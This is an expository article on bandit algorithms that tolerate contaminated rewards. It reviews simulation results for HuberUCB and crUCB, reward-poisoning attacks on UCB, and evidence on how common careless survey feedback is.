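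The learner in a simulation may also have had information that it could not have learned from corrupt data. Basu and colleagues set HuberUCB's cut-off for each arm to a tenth of that arm's clean standard deviation. For a 0/1 arm, the standard deviation narrows the success rate to at most two values. A standard deviation of 0.171, for example, means that the success rate is either 0.97 or 0.03.

The second experiment used Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and means of 0.1, 0.95 and 1 for the three arms. The corrupt rewards were centred on 100 for the two worse arms and −1,000 for the best one. With the distribution's usual scale and the experiment's cut-off, HuberUCB's estimates at ε = 0.03 would settle near 1.02 for arm 2 and 0.93 for arm 3, so it would prefer arm 2. Its regret would eventually grow by 0.05 per round, even if it looked logarithmic in a finite run. Medians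 would also favour arm 2, settling near 0.99 for arm 2 and 0.96 for arm 3.

The third experiment is a fairer test of skewed rewards. The arms follow Pareto distributions, which have a long upper tail, with means of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.57. HuberUCB again did best, and its faster variant did nearly as well except at high contamination. However, the best arm also has the highest median, about 0.42 against 0.25 for the next, so a learner could ignore the rare large rewards and still choose the best arm.

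### Ratings from a thousand students

Niss and Tewari wanted to use bandits in education, where a run may have no more rounds than there are students in a large university course. They simulated 1,000 rounds with five arms and ratings from 0 to 10. The best arm had a mean of 9 and the other four had a mean of 8. A coin flip decided whether each rating was corrupt, and corrupt ratings were drawn at random from ranges that lowered the best arm's average and raised the others'. They averaged the results over only ten runs.

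Contamination of 5% or 10% raised the regret of the crUCB algorithm only slightly. Algorithms designed for adversarial rewards, or for both random and adversarial rewards, did worse than the UCB algorithms even on clean data. The best of them, Tsallis-Inf, did even worse as contamination increased. The median-based algorithm of Kapoor and colleagues could match crUCB.

These contamination rates are about ten times what the proof for crUCB allows, which is less than 1% with these gaps and 1,000 rounds. The good results suggest that the condition is too strict for ordinary corruption, but the simulated adversary was weak, as Niss and Tewari acknowledge. An adversary would distort the averages most by giving the best arm a 0 and every other arm a 10. At ε = 0.1, the observed mean would then be lower for the best arm (8.1) than for the others (8.2).

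Timing mattered more than the contamination rate. When Niss and Tewari put all the corruption at the start of the run, every algorithm they tested did poorly, although Tsallis-Inf and a similar method recovered somewhat. They did not test Gupta, Koren and Talwar's algorithm, which in theory can recover from early corruption. In 1,000 rounds it would complete only one phase, so it would choose arms at random throughout.

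### Cartoon captions and cancer drugs

Mukherjee and colleagues tested best-arm identification on four Gaussian arms with means of 2.5, 2.3, 2.0 and 0.6. At ε = 0.1, successive elimination needed slightly fewer pulls with medians than with trimmed means, as the theory predicts for Gaussian rewards. Their gap-based algorithm needed the fewest pulls when it used narrower confidence intervals than their proof supports, but it did worse than successive elimination with the proven intervals.

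They also used two real data sets:

- **Captions.** Readers of *The New Yorker* rate cartoon captions as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny. Mukherjee and colleagues took four captions from one contest and looked for the funniest.
- **Drugs.** A public data set records how strongly 641 compounds inhibit various protein kinases, enzymes that cancer drugs often target. They took four compounds tested on one kinase and looked for the most effective.

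For the captions, the researchers drew Gaussian rewards around the real average ratings instead of using readers' individual ratings. For the drugs, they used the logarithm of a measure of each compound's effect, because earlier work had found it to be roughly Gaussian. They added the corruption themselves in both cases, so the experiments provide no evidence about how often readers or laboratories make errors.

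The corrupt rewards came from uniform distributions with random means, restricted so that the best arm still ranked first. This is far from the worst case. For rewards with a standard deviation of 1, 10% contamination can hide a gap of up to 0.28, more than the 0.2 between the two best arms in the Gaussian test.

### When ordinary averages do better

Robustness has a price on clean data. For Gaussian rewards, a median needs about 57% more observations than an average to reach the same precision. The price can be much higher for skewed rewards, because the median may favour the wrong arm. Basu and colleagues give an example with three clean arms that follow Weibull distributions:

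| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Median | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

A learner that compares medians would choose arm 2 and lose 0.33 per round, while one that compares averages would find arm 3. HuberUCB acts like a median when its cut-off is very small. It did best here with a cut-off of about four standard deviations, which agrees with the theory. In the experiments with contamination, however, Basu and colleagues used cut-offs between 0.1 and 1.5 standard deviations, and they explain that a smaller value seemed to work better for the 0/1 rewards. The best cut-off therefore depends on the shape of the clean reward distribution, which the learner may not know.

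Trimming a small share of the rewards usually adds little regret. When Niss and Tewari ran crUCB on clean ratings with various assumed contamination rates, regret rose only slightly. The assumed noise level σ mattered much more. Overestimating it could make results noticeably worse, while underestimating it could improve them, probably because the proven margins are wider than necessary.

Niss and Tewari also point out that bounded contamination may be harmless when there are few arms and large gaps. In their example, 5% contamination cannot reverse the order of the observed means, because even in the worst case the best arm would have an observed mean of 8.55 against 8.10. An ordinary UCB algorithm would then find the best arm in the long run.

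### Attacks that choose their moment

Deliberate attacks need far fewer corrupt rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker that sees the learner's choice first and picks a bad arm as its target. Whenever the learner pulls any other arm, the attacker lowers the reward enough to bring that arm's average below the target's by a safe margin. Jun and colleagues tested this with two Gaussian arms, against a UCB algorithm and against ε-greedy, which pulls the arm with the best average except for occasional random choices. (Its ε is unrelated to the contamination rate.)

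| Algorithm | Rounds | Pulls of the worse arm, no attack | Pulls of the worse arm, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 10,000 | 6 | 9,994 |
| UCB | 10 million | 156 | 9,999,998 |

The attacker changed only rewards from the better arm, so two corrupt rewards in ten million were enough to mislead the UCB algorithm. Those two changes could be large because Jun and colleagues assume unbounded rewards. They note that bounded or discrete rewards would need a new analysis.

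They prove that the total size of the changes grows only with log T. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) reduces this to √(log T) for UCB, even when the attacker does not know how long the run will last. Between ten thousand and ten million rounds, log T grows by 75% and its square root by only 32%. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) extends the attacks to other algorithms and to learners that update only periodically. An attacker can change the rewards such a learner has stored before its next update.

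Random corruption at the same overall rate would be harmless. Even if each reward were corrupted independently with probability ε = 0.01, about 100,000 of ten million rewards would be corrupt, but an arm's first two rewards would both be corrupt in only one run in 10,000. The attacker instead corrupts every reward from the better arm, so no median or trimmed mean can recover that arm's clean value. These experiments therefore violate the assumption that each arm has a fixed corruption rate below one half, so they are not evidence against the guarantees under Huber contamination.

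Wang and colleagues explain that an adversary who had to act before the learner chose would need to lower the best arm's reward in every round to have the same effect. In the UCB experiment, that would mean ten million changes instead of two.

### What the mite counts can show

The varroa-mite counts that motivate Basu and colleagues are real data. They vary far more than a Poisson distribution allows, but this alone does not establish contamination. Two very different explanations would each give a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 200:

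- **Recording errors.** Clean counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 80, but 1% of the records are wrong and show about 2,080 mites.
- **Differences between hives.** Every count is correct, but the expected number of fallen mites varies from hive to hive with a standard deviation of 200.

A second count of the same mites would help to separate them, because it would reveal counting errors but leave real differences unchanged.

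The beekeeper's choice of method should depend on why some counts are very high. If they are errors, the learner should limit their influence. If they are genuine, they are part of the reward, and a robust estimate could underrate a treatment that kills huge numbers of mites in badly infested hives.

This example also conflicts with the model's assumption that a treatment's clean distribution stays fixed. Mites develop resistance, so the distribution changes with use, and beekeepers have to rotate treatments from year to year. A learner that makes one choice a year would also have very few pulls.

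### How common bad feedback is

Surveys provide some measured rates of corrupt feedback. Niss and Tewari cite research in which 2% to 30% of participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, gave low-quality answers even after screening for fraud. For surveys more generally, they cite estimates of careless answers from 1% to 30%, most often 8% to 12%.

Niss and Tewari describe an earlier experiment in which a bandit algorithm used ratings from 1 to 10 by 150 paid participants to choose explanations of mathematics problems. The table shows the largest difference in mean rating that contamination at these rates could hide on that scale.

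| Corrupt ratings | Corruption independent of the true rating | Corruption dependent on the true rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 points | 0.36 points |
| 10% | 1.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 30% | 3.9 points | 5.4 points |

Contamination would rarely change which explanation a learner chooses at a rate of 2%, but at 30% it could hide most realistic differences. The learner would therefore need a much better estimate of the rate than the published range provides.

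These figures are for careless people, not for fake clicks or fake reviews, which may be more or less common. In *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025) describe click fraud and fake reviews as pervasive in deployed systems. They tested a robust ranking algorithm on data from Yelp, MovieLens and the music service LastFM. In a representative set of experiments with 40,000 rounds, its regret was 97% lower than a leading non-robust method's and 92% lower than an earlier robust method's. They tested a range of corruption levels under a fixed budget, so the results measure how well the algorithm handles corruption, not how much corruption real platforms face.

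### Do real errors behave like coin flips?

In the basic model, the coin flip that decides whether a reward is corrupted is independent of both the arm and its clean reward. This is probably not true of careless answers, which are generally not a random sample, according to survey research that Niss and Tewari cite. For example, students who find an explanation confusing may be more likely to give up and rate it at random. In that case, the random ratings replace mostly low ones, as a malicious adversary's might, and the last column of the table applies.

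The error rate can also depend on the arm. Suppose careless readers give random ratings that average 5.5, and they make up 20% of those who see a long explanation but only 5% of those who see a short one. If the clean means are 8.0 for the long explanation and 7.7 for the short one, the observed means are 7.50 and 7.59. The worse explanation gets the higher observed mean, although nobody tried to deceive the learner. A robust method can allow for this by using the higher rate, 20%, as its cap on contamination for both arms.

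Fake clicks can be even more selective, since malware that clicks on one company's advertisements contaminates only some arms. Niss and Tewari also mention activity trackers that mistake vigorous arm movements for running. If a health app uses such a tracker to compare exercises, the tracker's errors depend on the exercise and recur whenever the app recommends that exercise.

Broader versions of the model may still cover such errors, because they allow a different contaminating distribution for each arm and corruption that depends on the clean reward. But they assume that errors in different rounds are independent, which can fail when one careless participant rates many items or a bot clicks hundreds of times within minutes. If each reward were corrupted independently with probability ε = 0.1, all of an arm's first ten rewards would be corrupted about once in ten billion runs, whereas a bot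 that becomes active when an advertisement launches could corrupt all ten in every run.
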